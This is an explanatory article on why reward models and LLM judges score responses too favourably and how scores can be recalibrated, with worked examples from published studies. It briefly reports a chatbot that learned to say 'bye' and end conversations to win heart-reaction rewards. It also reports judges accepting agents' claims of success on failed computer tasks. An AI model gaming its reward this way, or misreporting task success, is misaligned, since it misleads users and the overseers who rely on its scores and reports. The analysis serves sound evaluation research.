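# Positive-score bias in reward models and LLM judges, and how scores are recalibrated

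## Reward models, LLM judges and what it means to score too favourably

Developers of large language models need to grade far more responses than people could grade by hand, so they use other models for most of the grading. They train a reward model on human or automatic labels to score responses, then use its scores as the reward when they train another model. An LLM judge is a language model that they prompt, and sometimes also train, to grade a response with a verdict or a number. The policy is the model that writes the responses, whether developers are training it or only sampling from it.

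Positive-score bias is a scorer's tendency to rate responses more favourably than careful human labellers would. Different faults can cause it, and fixing one may not fix another. This section explains where the scores come from, then defines the terms needed to tell these faults apart.

### How a reward model learns to score

The commonest recipe starts from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the numbers predict the picks. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook of the field, gives the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

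P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The training loss for a pair, −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where s is the score and σ is the logistic function, also depends only on the difference. A pairwise scorer, which is trained only on such comparisons, therefore has no natural zero. Adding an offset, such as 50, to every score, or a different offset for each prompt, would leave the loss unchanged. A pairwise scorer's scores can be called too high only after somebody sets a pass mark.

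A pointwise scorer learns from single responses that annotators or an automatic check have labelled good or bad, or rated on a scale. With good/bad labels, the model outputs a probability p that the response is good. Its loss is −log p when the label is good and −log(1 − p) when the label is bad. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a good response and 2.30 for a bad one. Here the level of the score has meaning, and it rises with the share of good labels in the training set, so mostly positive labels push scores up. Process reward models, common in mathematical reasoning, are pointwise scorers that score each step of a solution and not only the final answer.

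Expressing p as log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), often makes a uniform offset easier to see. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.95 has 2.94. Log-odds have no upper limit, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the same offset in log-odds can change two probabilities by different amounts. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.82, but raises 0.95 only to 0.99.

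### How a judge's answer becomes a score

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judge prompts into four forms: a numeric score, a yes/no question, a comparison of two responses, and a multiple-choice question. Numeric scores and yes/no questions can grade a single response. But a developer who reads only the printed answer, such as "Yes", misses the probability the model assigned to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before printing it.

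Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn those probabilities into a score by dividing the total probability of all tokens that amount to "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" together. If "Yes" has 0.72 and "No" has 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 on other words, the score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, and the log-odds are log(0.72 / 0.18) = 1.39. The plain verdict would be "Yes" whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99.

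*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates a judge's score by multiplying each possible rating by the probability the judge assigns it and adding the results. A judge that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 gives a score of 7.6, and one that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 gives 8.4. Taking the most likely rating would give 8 in both cases. In the comparisons in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), taking the most likely rating produced more ties than any other method, which lowered accuracy.

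### Where the scores go

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes a response, the scorer grades it, and an update makes high-scoring responses likelier. Enough of this can push the policy towards text that the scorer overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

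reward = score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, a training run estimates it from the sampled text as the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the starting model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on this difference. Most implementations had this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert.

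GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, grades on a curve. It scores several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean score and usually divides by their standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses score 87, 81, 79 and 73 out of 100. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training makes the 87 and the 81 more likely and the 79 and the 73 less likely, although all four scores are high. Adding a constant to every score would not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean removes it. This is one reason a general rise in scores can be harmless. If all four responses scored the same, every advantage would be zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that such groups give no gradient.

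### One hundred responses and a lenient judge

Suppose careful annotators have labelled 100 responses, and a judge has then given each a verdict.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Bad | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of responses that are good, is 60%. The judge agrees with the annotators on 58 + 10 = 68 responses, an accuracy of 68%, but it does much worse on bad responses than on good ones. Its true positive rate, the share of good responses that it accepts, is 58/60 or 97%. Its true negative rate, the share of bad responses that it rejects, is only 10/40 or 25%. The false positive rate, the share of bad responses that it accepts, is the remaining 75%. The separation index J, also known as Youden's index, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here is 0.97 − 0.75 = 0.22. A perfect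 judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepted everything would have a J of 0, no better than chance, even though its accuracy would be 60%.

Real judges have had similar results. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on checking feedback for 366 faulty student programs, and found true positive rates mostly above 96% and true negative rates mostly below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which made the judges look good. With that proportion, a judge with the rates in the table would be 91% accurate, and one that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate.

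A judge's accuracy changes with the base rate, while its J stays the same as long as the responses in the new set are no harder to judge. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend choosing judges by J, or by the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which gives the same ranking. In one of their cases, a test set with 8.3% policy violations, a judge with a J of 0.49 had higher accuracy than one with a J of 0.61.

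The share of responses that a judge passes depends on the base rate too:

pass rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For the 100 responses, this gives 0.58 + 0.30, or 88%, against a true rate of 60%. If 95% of the responses were good, the same judge would pass just under 96% of them. The excess would almost disappear, even though the judge would still pass three in four bad responses. When most responses are good, a high average score is therefore neither a sign of bias nor proof that the judge is sound.

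*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an imperfect judge's raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is low and too low when it is high. For the judge in the table, the change happens at a true accuracy of 95.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the stricter claim that the pass rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge. That is true across base rates, but at a single base rate, wrongly passed and wrongly failed responses can cancel out. An imperfect judge also shrinks differences between policies by the factor J. If 60% of one policy's responses are good and 80% of another's, the judge in the table passes 88% and 92%.

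A judge is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are good. Of the 88 responses that the judge accepted, 66% were good, and of the 12 that it rejected, 17% were. If it had scored each acceptance 0.95, it would be poorly calibrated. Changing those scores to 0.66 and scoring each rejection 0.17 would calibrate it, but it would not catch any more bad responses. A judge that scored all 100 responses 0.60 would also be calibrated, but its J would be 0.

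### Three faults that look alike

Suppose annotators rate five responses from 3 to 7 out of 10, where 6 and above counts as good. Three faulty judges can give these responses the same inflated average.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Judge with an offset | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Judge with a high false positive rate | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
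| Judge with bunched scores | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

With an offset of three points, a judge scores every response, good or bad, three points above its human rating. The order of the responses doesn't change, so raising the pass mark from 6 to 9 corrects every verdict. Real judges do differ widely in how high they score overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that 12 LLM essay graders differed mainly in severity, which spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000.

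Judges can score too low as well as too high. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings by workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. Twenty-nine set-ups scored lower than the workers, and the median set-up was 1.18 points too low on a nine-point scale. Workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share accepted by the judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Two judges whose average scores were 4.4 points apart agreed equally well with the workers on which of two responses was better, about 60% of the time with ties counted as half, so a ranking test would not have distinguished them. The differences in scores are not just constant offsets, though, since 60% is not far above guessing. Each response also had only one worker's rating as a reference.

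A high false positive rate has to be interpreted more carefully, because an offset can cause it. If every score rises and the pass mark stays the same, more bad responses pass, along with more good ones. Signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models, distinguishes sensitivity, the distance between the scores of good and bad responses, from the criterion, the position of the pass mark.

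If the scores behind the verdicts in the table of 100 responses follow two bell curves of equal width, acceptance rates of 97% and 75% put the curves 1.16 standard deviations apart. The best pass mark would then be stricter, accepting 72% of the good responses and 28% of the bad, for a J of 0.44, double the current value. The remaining errors occur because good and bad responses overlap in score, and no offset can separate them. In the table of five, for example, any mark low enough to pass D and E also passes A and C. Detecting this overlap requires comparing the scores with human labels and computing J at every possible pass mark. Yes/no verdicts alone do not allow that, so they cannot show how much of a high false positive rate is due to leniency.

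Bunched scores produce ties. B, C and D all get 8, so no pass mark accepts D without the other two. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate pairs of responses for which they also had preferences from OpenAI's GPT-4. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated the response GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied on 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, it tied on about 27%. The token probabilities preserve some of the lost order, and using them instead of the printed rating raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

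How a judge spreads its scores seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model. On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B clustered its scores near 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale. In Lyu and Thompson's data, however, GPT-OSS-120B clustered its scores near the pass mark of 7. Its average was only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted 78.4% of the responses and they accepted 61.1%, so a judge with a nearly correct average can still cluster its scores and accept too many responses.

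A judge can have more than one of these faults. In the same data, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 points too high on average, accepted 97.9% of the responses, and gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had distinguished. Subtracting 0.91 from each of its scores would correct the average, but the pairs it had scored equally would still be tied.

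## How mostly positive labels raise a trained model's scores

A pointwise scorer learns from its training labels what good responses look like and how common they are. How common good responses are in training affects every score it gives. If most of the labels are positive, a response with nothing particular for or against it will score well above 0.5.

### The base rate inside every score

Take all the training responses that look alike to the scorer, and let q be the share of them labelled good. If the scorer gives each one the probability p, its average cross-entropy loss on the group is

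−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q. With enough data and capacity, the scorer therefore outputs q, the share of good labels among responses similar to the one it is scoring.

Bayes' rule splits this share into two factors. Let x stand for the features of the response that the scorer can detect, and π for the base rate in the training labels. Then

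q / (1 − q) = [P(x | good) / P(x | bad)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common these features are among good responses than among bad ones. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of the score = log likelihood ratio + log-odds of the base rate

The model's log-odds that a response is good are the log likelihood ratio of the response's features plus the log ratio of positive to negative labels, which is the same for every response. If 80% of the labels are positive, the second term is log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose a response has features that are twice as common among bad responses as among good ones. Its log likelihood ratio is −0.69, so its log-odds are 0.69 and it scores 0.67. With balanced labels, it would score 0.33.

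| Evidence | 50% positive labels | 80% positive labels | 95% positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 against | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 1 against | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 to 1 in favour | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, a scorer trained on balanced labels rejects any response that the evidence counts against. A scorer trained on 80% positive labels rejects a response only when the evidence is more than 4 to 1 against it, and one trained on 95% positive labels only when the evidence is more than 19 to 1 against it.

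The added term is an offset in log-odds, so it doesn't change the order of the responses. A developer who knows both base rates can move a score from one to the other:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the new base rate − log-odds of the old base rate

The score of 0.67 has odds of 2. Moving it from a base rate of 80% to one of 30% multiplies those odds by (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.8 / 0.2), which gives odds of 0.21 and a score of 0.18.

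### When the added term is correct and when it is a bias

Whether 0.67 is too high depends on what share of the responses being graded are good. Suppose that 10% of good responses and 20% of bad ones have the features in the example. Among 800 good and 200 bad responses, 80 good ones and 40 bad ones have these features, so 67% of the responses with them are good and the score is correct. Among 500 good and 500 bad responses, the counts are 50 and 100, so 33% are good, but the scorer still gives them 0.67.

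This kind of change happens in practice when the problems get harder. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and treated its scores as the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models writing the solutions, was right 80% of the time. The average gap between score and actual success rate, measured by grouping similar scores, was 0.10. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen-2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the gap grew to 0.35. Overestimates accounted for about 97% of the squared error.

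If the scores had been perfectly calibrated on the first set, the formula would multiply their odds by 0.024 for the second. A score of 0.80 would fall to 0.09, and 0.95 to 0.32. The formula assumes that good responses look the same in both sets and that bad ones do too, but wrong solutions to harder problems may be more convincing. The base rate alone also doesn't explain the differences between models on AIME. The gap was 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved only 0.4% of the problems, and 0.51 for a distilled reasoning model that solved 14%. Perhaps the weaker model's mistakes were easier to spot.

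Scores also come out too high when the labels overstate quality. Suppose annotators pass every good response and a share f of the bad ones. For a response with probability q of being good, the scorer then learns to output q + f(1 − q) instead of q. With f = 0.25, a response with a one-in-three chance of being good scores 0.50, one that is certainly bad scores 0.25, and one that is certainly good still scores 1. The base-rate formula can't correct this because the error isn't a constant offset in log-odds. A calibration check won't reveal it either if the held-out labels come from the same annotators.

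Process reward models are especially prone to this problem because human labels for every step are expensive. Many developers use Monte Carlo labels instead. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a scorer trained this way estimates the completing model's chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step can therefore get a high label if the model corrects the mistake later in the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found such false positives in Monte Carlo labels, along with correct steps whose labels were too low.

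How the developer turns completions into labels can make this worse. If a step counts as good when any of eight completions succeeds, a mistake that the model recovers from 10% of the time would be labelled good 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57). In its early trials, the Qwen team estimated labels from the success rate of eight completions per step. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the resulting scorers were much worse at finding wrong steps than one trained on human labels.

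Even a perfect fit to Monte Carlo labels gives scores that are too high if a stronger model made the labels. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − policy's success rate = (score − labelling model's success rate) + (labelling model's success rate − policy's success rate)

If the labelling model succeeds from a given step 80% of the time and the policy succeeds 50% of the time, the second part is 0.30, however well the scorer has learned its labels. Qiao and colleagues trained a scorer for problems with images and compared its scores with success rates. The errors centred on zero for new problems from a source used in training, when the original labelling model supplied the labels. The scores were too high on average when a weaker model with 2 billion parameters completed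 the solutions, and the overestimate was larger on an unfamiliar set of problems.

### Why comparisons do not teach an offset

Each comparison contains one preferred response and one rejected response, so a pairwise scorer's training data never has a surplus of positive labels. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising or lowering both by the same amount doesn't change it. The cross-entropy loss on the same two responses does depend on their average score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, a training method that uses comparisons partly for this reason.

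The drawback is that the scores have no fixed zero point, so the average score for each prompt can depend on features unrelated to quality.

Meta used a preference model to train the chat characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. When the team picked prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, it got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. It switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score, because an offset shared by all of a prompt's responses does not affect that variation. The team also kept the best of several responses for further training only if its score passed a fixed threshold. Without a zero point common to all prompts, such a threshold can be strict for one prompt and lenient for another.

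### Correct steps in wrong solutions

Labels for individual steps can be mostly positive even when most of the solutions are wrong. PRM800K is a public set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions, which OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). 73.1% of the steps there are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions reach the correct answer.

OpenAI's way of collecting the labels produced both numbers. About 95% of the labels come from a second phase, in which OpenAI mainly showed annotators solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from its current reward model. Annotators stopped at the first bad step, so a solution that went wrong at its eighth step would add seven acceptable steps and one bad one. In the smaller first phase, where annotators labelled several alternatives for each step, 85.1% of the solutions ended correctly but only 58.6% of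 the steps were correct. Because OpenAI looked for wrong answers, PRM800K doesn't fit the explanation Agrawal and colleagues suggest, that step labels are mostly positive partly because correct answers are easier to collect.

A base rate of 73.1% positive labels adds 1.00 to the log-odds, and the real surplus may be larger. The second phase has roughly 760,000 labels on at most 75,000 solutions, or about ten per solution. Each solution can have only one bad step, so bad steps should make up no more than about 10% of that phase, yet 25.9% of its steps do not count as correct. Neutral steps, which the labelling instructions define as correct and reasonable but not moving the solution forward, probably make up the difference. Counting them as good would make about 90% of the training labels positive, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds. Despite the imbalance, OpenAI's small-scale tests suggested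 that choosing convincing wrong answers to label improved the reward model.

Many existing process reward models accept most wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues collected results on PRMBench, a test that Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built mainly by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The last column is J, the separation index, calculated from the other two.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | J |
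|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.26 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.26 |

Qwen-PRM-7B is the same Qwen model that Park and colleagues tested. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that existing models consistently accept too many steps, but GenPRM-7B does the opposite, rejecting almost half of the correct ones. Song and colleagues report another strict scorer, Skywork-7B, which accepted 30.1% of correct steps and rejected 79.7% of wrong ones. (They also give two very different overall scores for what seems to be the same model, 36.2 and 65.1, so this result needs some caution.)

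Qwen-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B have the same J although they are biased in opposite directions. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example of a lenient judge, the average scores of correct and wrong steps are about 1.2 standard deviations apart for Qwen-PRM-7B and 0.7 for GenPRM-7B. Qwen-PRM-7B would then be better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, but its pass mark would be poorly placed.

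Even that pass mark may be reasonable for this test. A PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong, so about 84% of the steps are correct. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a perfectly calibrated scorer that separated correct from wrong steps as well as Qwen-PRM-7B does would, with a pass mark of 0.5, accept 98% of the correct steps and 80% of the wrong ones. Qwen-PRM-7B is slightly stricter, accepting 95% and 69%. When a scorer is weak and most steps are correct, the pass mark that minimises total errors accepts most of the wrong steps. Such a pass mark may still be a bad choice if accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

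A model's score also depends on what the benchmark counts as a wrong step. PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors even though they don't make a solution incorrect. Qwen-PRM-7B scored 49.0 on redundant steps and 78.5 on false statements made with confidence, using PRMBench's main score, which combines performance on correct and wrong steps. The model did much better on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Agrawal and colleagues report separate accuracies for ProcessBench's two classes of solutions. The lower of the two was 71.0% on grade-school problems, 67.0% on MATH problems and 54.6% on olympiad problems, compared with 30.7% on PRMBench.

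These results fit the base-rate explanation but do not prove it. The scorers differ in training data, design and sometimes size. Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, learned from a filtered mixture of human and automatic labels, not from PRM800K alone. A direct test would vary only the share of positive labels.

### User reactions

Chatbot users usually react to one answer at a time, so their reactions suit pointwise training. The share of positive labels depends on how the developer treats unrated answers. Counting them all as negative can give a very different share from counting only explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

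Meta took the second approach with "love" reactions, the hearts users can give to answers from its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of answers received a heart. They raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples, then trained a reward model with cross-entropy to predict whether an answer would get one.

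The result shows that scores can be too high even when positive labels are a small minority, if they are more common in training than in use. Answers from Meta's baseline model had an average score of 0.0221, about 22 times the live rate of hearts. To correct for the drop in positive labels from 10% in training to 0.1% in use, the formula divides the odds of each score by 111. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.009, and 0.0221 becomes 0.0002. Applying the formula to the average score would not give the average corrected score, because a few high-scoring answers account for much of the total.

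The scores were wrong in absolute terms but still ranked models well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, average scores on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. When Meta trained two new versions partly on these scores, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the live rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

However, users also give hearts for reasons other than quality. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since users often react at the end of a conversation. In the version trained most heavily on the scores, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations ended for no reason. Correcting the base rate would not fix this, because the problem is which messages get hearts.

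The base rate of positive labels can also differ between types of request. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between, for example, romantic role play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions from the type of request, without judging the answer.

Suppose users approve of 90% of role-play answers and 60% of image answers. The base rates give odds of approval of 9 to 1 for role play and 1.5 to 1 for images. A role-play answer with evidence of 2 to 1 against it and an image answer with evidence of 3 to 1 in its favour both end up with odds of 4.5 to 1, which is a score of 0.82. If the two types are equally common, a scorer that looks only at the type of request will rank a random approved answer above a random disapproved one 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

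Han and colleagues' reward model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, so some of that score may come from recognising those conversations. The 0.95 correlation is better evidence that the model responds to the answers, because every version of the chatbot received the same prompts.

Using a separate base rate for each type of request would remove the score differences between types, but if a scorer had learned only the type, its adjusted scores could not distinguish one answer from another. Nie and colleagues also found other shortcuts. The scorer favoured long answers over clarifying questions because users often waited until the final answer to give a thumbs-up. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Nie and colleagues decided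 not to use these models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, but they kept two of them, which predicted thumbs-up reactions and whether the user would continue the conversation, as extra scores for choosing training examples.

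## Why prompted LLM judges approve too much

Many prompted LLM judges approve too much even when they haven't been trained on any labels for the task, so a surplus of positive labels in a grading set can't explain their verdicts. The four main candidate explanations are that the model's training made it agreeable, that it can't find the errors, that the grading criteria are vague, and that it starts out more inclined to answer "Yes" than "No".

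### How large the lean is

Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of feedback on faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model wrote feedback on all 366 programs, then judged the feedback from all 14 models, including its own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. On this labelled feedback, most of the judges had true positive rates above 96% and true negative rates below 25%.

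Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but also 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its J is therefore 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. On average, the judges overestimated how much feedback was valid, but the largest single error was an underestimate, when one judge passed only 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus although 92.8% of it was valid.

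Researchers had noticed the lean earlier. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers in the prompt. They assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability c and otherwise says "correct" with probability m, which they called its leniency. This implies

true positive rate = c + (1 − c) × m

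false positive rate = (1 − c) × m

so c is the same as J. Llama-2 70B had a leniency of 0.99 and a c of 0.66, which means it would accept 34% of wrong answers. Llama-3 70B had a leniency of 0.90, but its c was 0.87, so it would accept only 12%. GPT-4's leniency was 0.69, and it would accept 9%. A high leniency does little damage when a judge is rarely in doubt.

LLM judges of mathematics can also approve too much. On MATH500, one model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a Youden's J of 0.50, according to Gupta and Joshi, who credit the figures to Cai and colleagues. A checker that compared final answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

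Numeric ratings can be too high as well. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5 before they trained it as a reward model. They used 15 videos for each of 16 aspects of quality. The model's average rating was 0.77 points above the human average (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.90). It overrated the videos on 15 aspects, by as much as 1.68 points for pacing, and underrated them only on rhythm, by 0.23 points. Fifteen videos are too few to say much about any one aspect.

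Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on computers and phones. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, saw its last five screenshots, and decided whether it had completed the task. Sun and colleagues also picked out 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the annotators had disagreed.

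| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Hard failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 0.78 | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 12.1% | 0.75 | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 12.8% | 0.68 | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 0.66 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 0.46 | 98.5% |

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest. This is partly because 57% of the attempts were failures, so even a judge with equal error rates on failures and successes would make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Claude Opus 4.8's error rates are close to equal, at 11.1% on failures and 8.9% on successes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same J but accepts nearly twice as many failures, so the two differ mostly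 in their pass marks.

### Errors that judges miss

A judge that approves any response in which it finds no mistake will accept nearly all good responses and many bad ones, even if it has no general preference for approval.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that some mistakes are hard for every model to catch. All 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently missed 75% of it, only about 2% would have got past all 14. Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and a simple majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

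Judges also have more trouble catching mistakes made by stronger models. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers whose true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models generating the answers got stronger. Testing a judge on weak models' answers could therefore greatly overstate how well it would catch a strong model's mistakes.

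In the computer tasks, judges were worse at catching failures that depended on reading the screen than failures of planning, which often show in the agent's written reasoning. Sun and colleagues argue that judges rely too heavily on the agent's own account, so they can approve a failed task when the agent reports success. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changes to the screenshots altered only 5–7%, about as many as changed when the same judge was run twice with some randomness. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text helped the judges more than it misled them. If Sun and colleagues' explanation is right, removing the text should also make judges less lenient, but they did not report whether it did.

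Reference answers make many errors easier to find. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the verified answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and asked them to grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time, and 68% of their errors were acceptances of wrong answers. More reasoning did not lower this share, which was 69% at the default reasoning effort and 67% at low effort.

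That 68%, like the three-to-one ratio on the computer tasks, depends partly on how many of the answers were wrong. The labels are also partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on an answer. A wrong answer that every judge accepted would therefore not count as an error.

Missed errors can't fully explain why judges approve too much, because a judge that finds no evidence either way could just as well reject the answer. Judges also approve some answers whose errors are obvious. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the trivia answers with "Yes" or "Sure", some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, marked many of these replies correct. The researchers suspected that these judges had lost track of which answer they were meant to grade.

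### Vague criteria

A judge may also detect a flaw but misjudge whether it matters. In the trivia test, GPT-4 rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the required answer. The prompt included the full reference answer, so GPT-4 could have identified what was missing. It probably had trouble determining how complete an answer had to be.

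Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that set out grading rules. Ten models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort, gave 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The split between the two kinds of error can be calculated from the totals and percentages they report.

| Prompt | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 330 | 76 | 406 |
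| Detailed | 249 | 226 | 475 |

The detailed prompt removed about a quarter of the wrong acceptances but tripled the wrong rejections, so it seems to have made the judges stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wrong acceptances fell as a share of errors for nine of the ten models, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the share fell from 64% to 14%. Clearer criteria may not explain the change, because the detailed prompt also added worked examples and a step-by-step reasoning procedure.

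In a more controlled test of criteria, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate the same 240 videos with and without a rubric, a weighted list of things to check. They took its ratings both as printed numbers and as averages of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities.

| How the rating was read | Excess without a rubric | Excess with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Printed number | +1.10 | +1.00 |
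| Probability-weighted average | +0.55 | +0.77 |

The rubric slightly reduced the model's excess over the human average in one case and increased it in the other. It made the scores less bunched, but the model still rated the videos well above the human average. Vague criteria therefore don't explain most of this model's positive bias, at least with the rubrics that Tang and colleagues used.

### The balance of examples in the prompt

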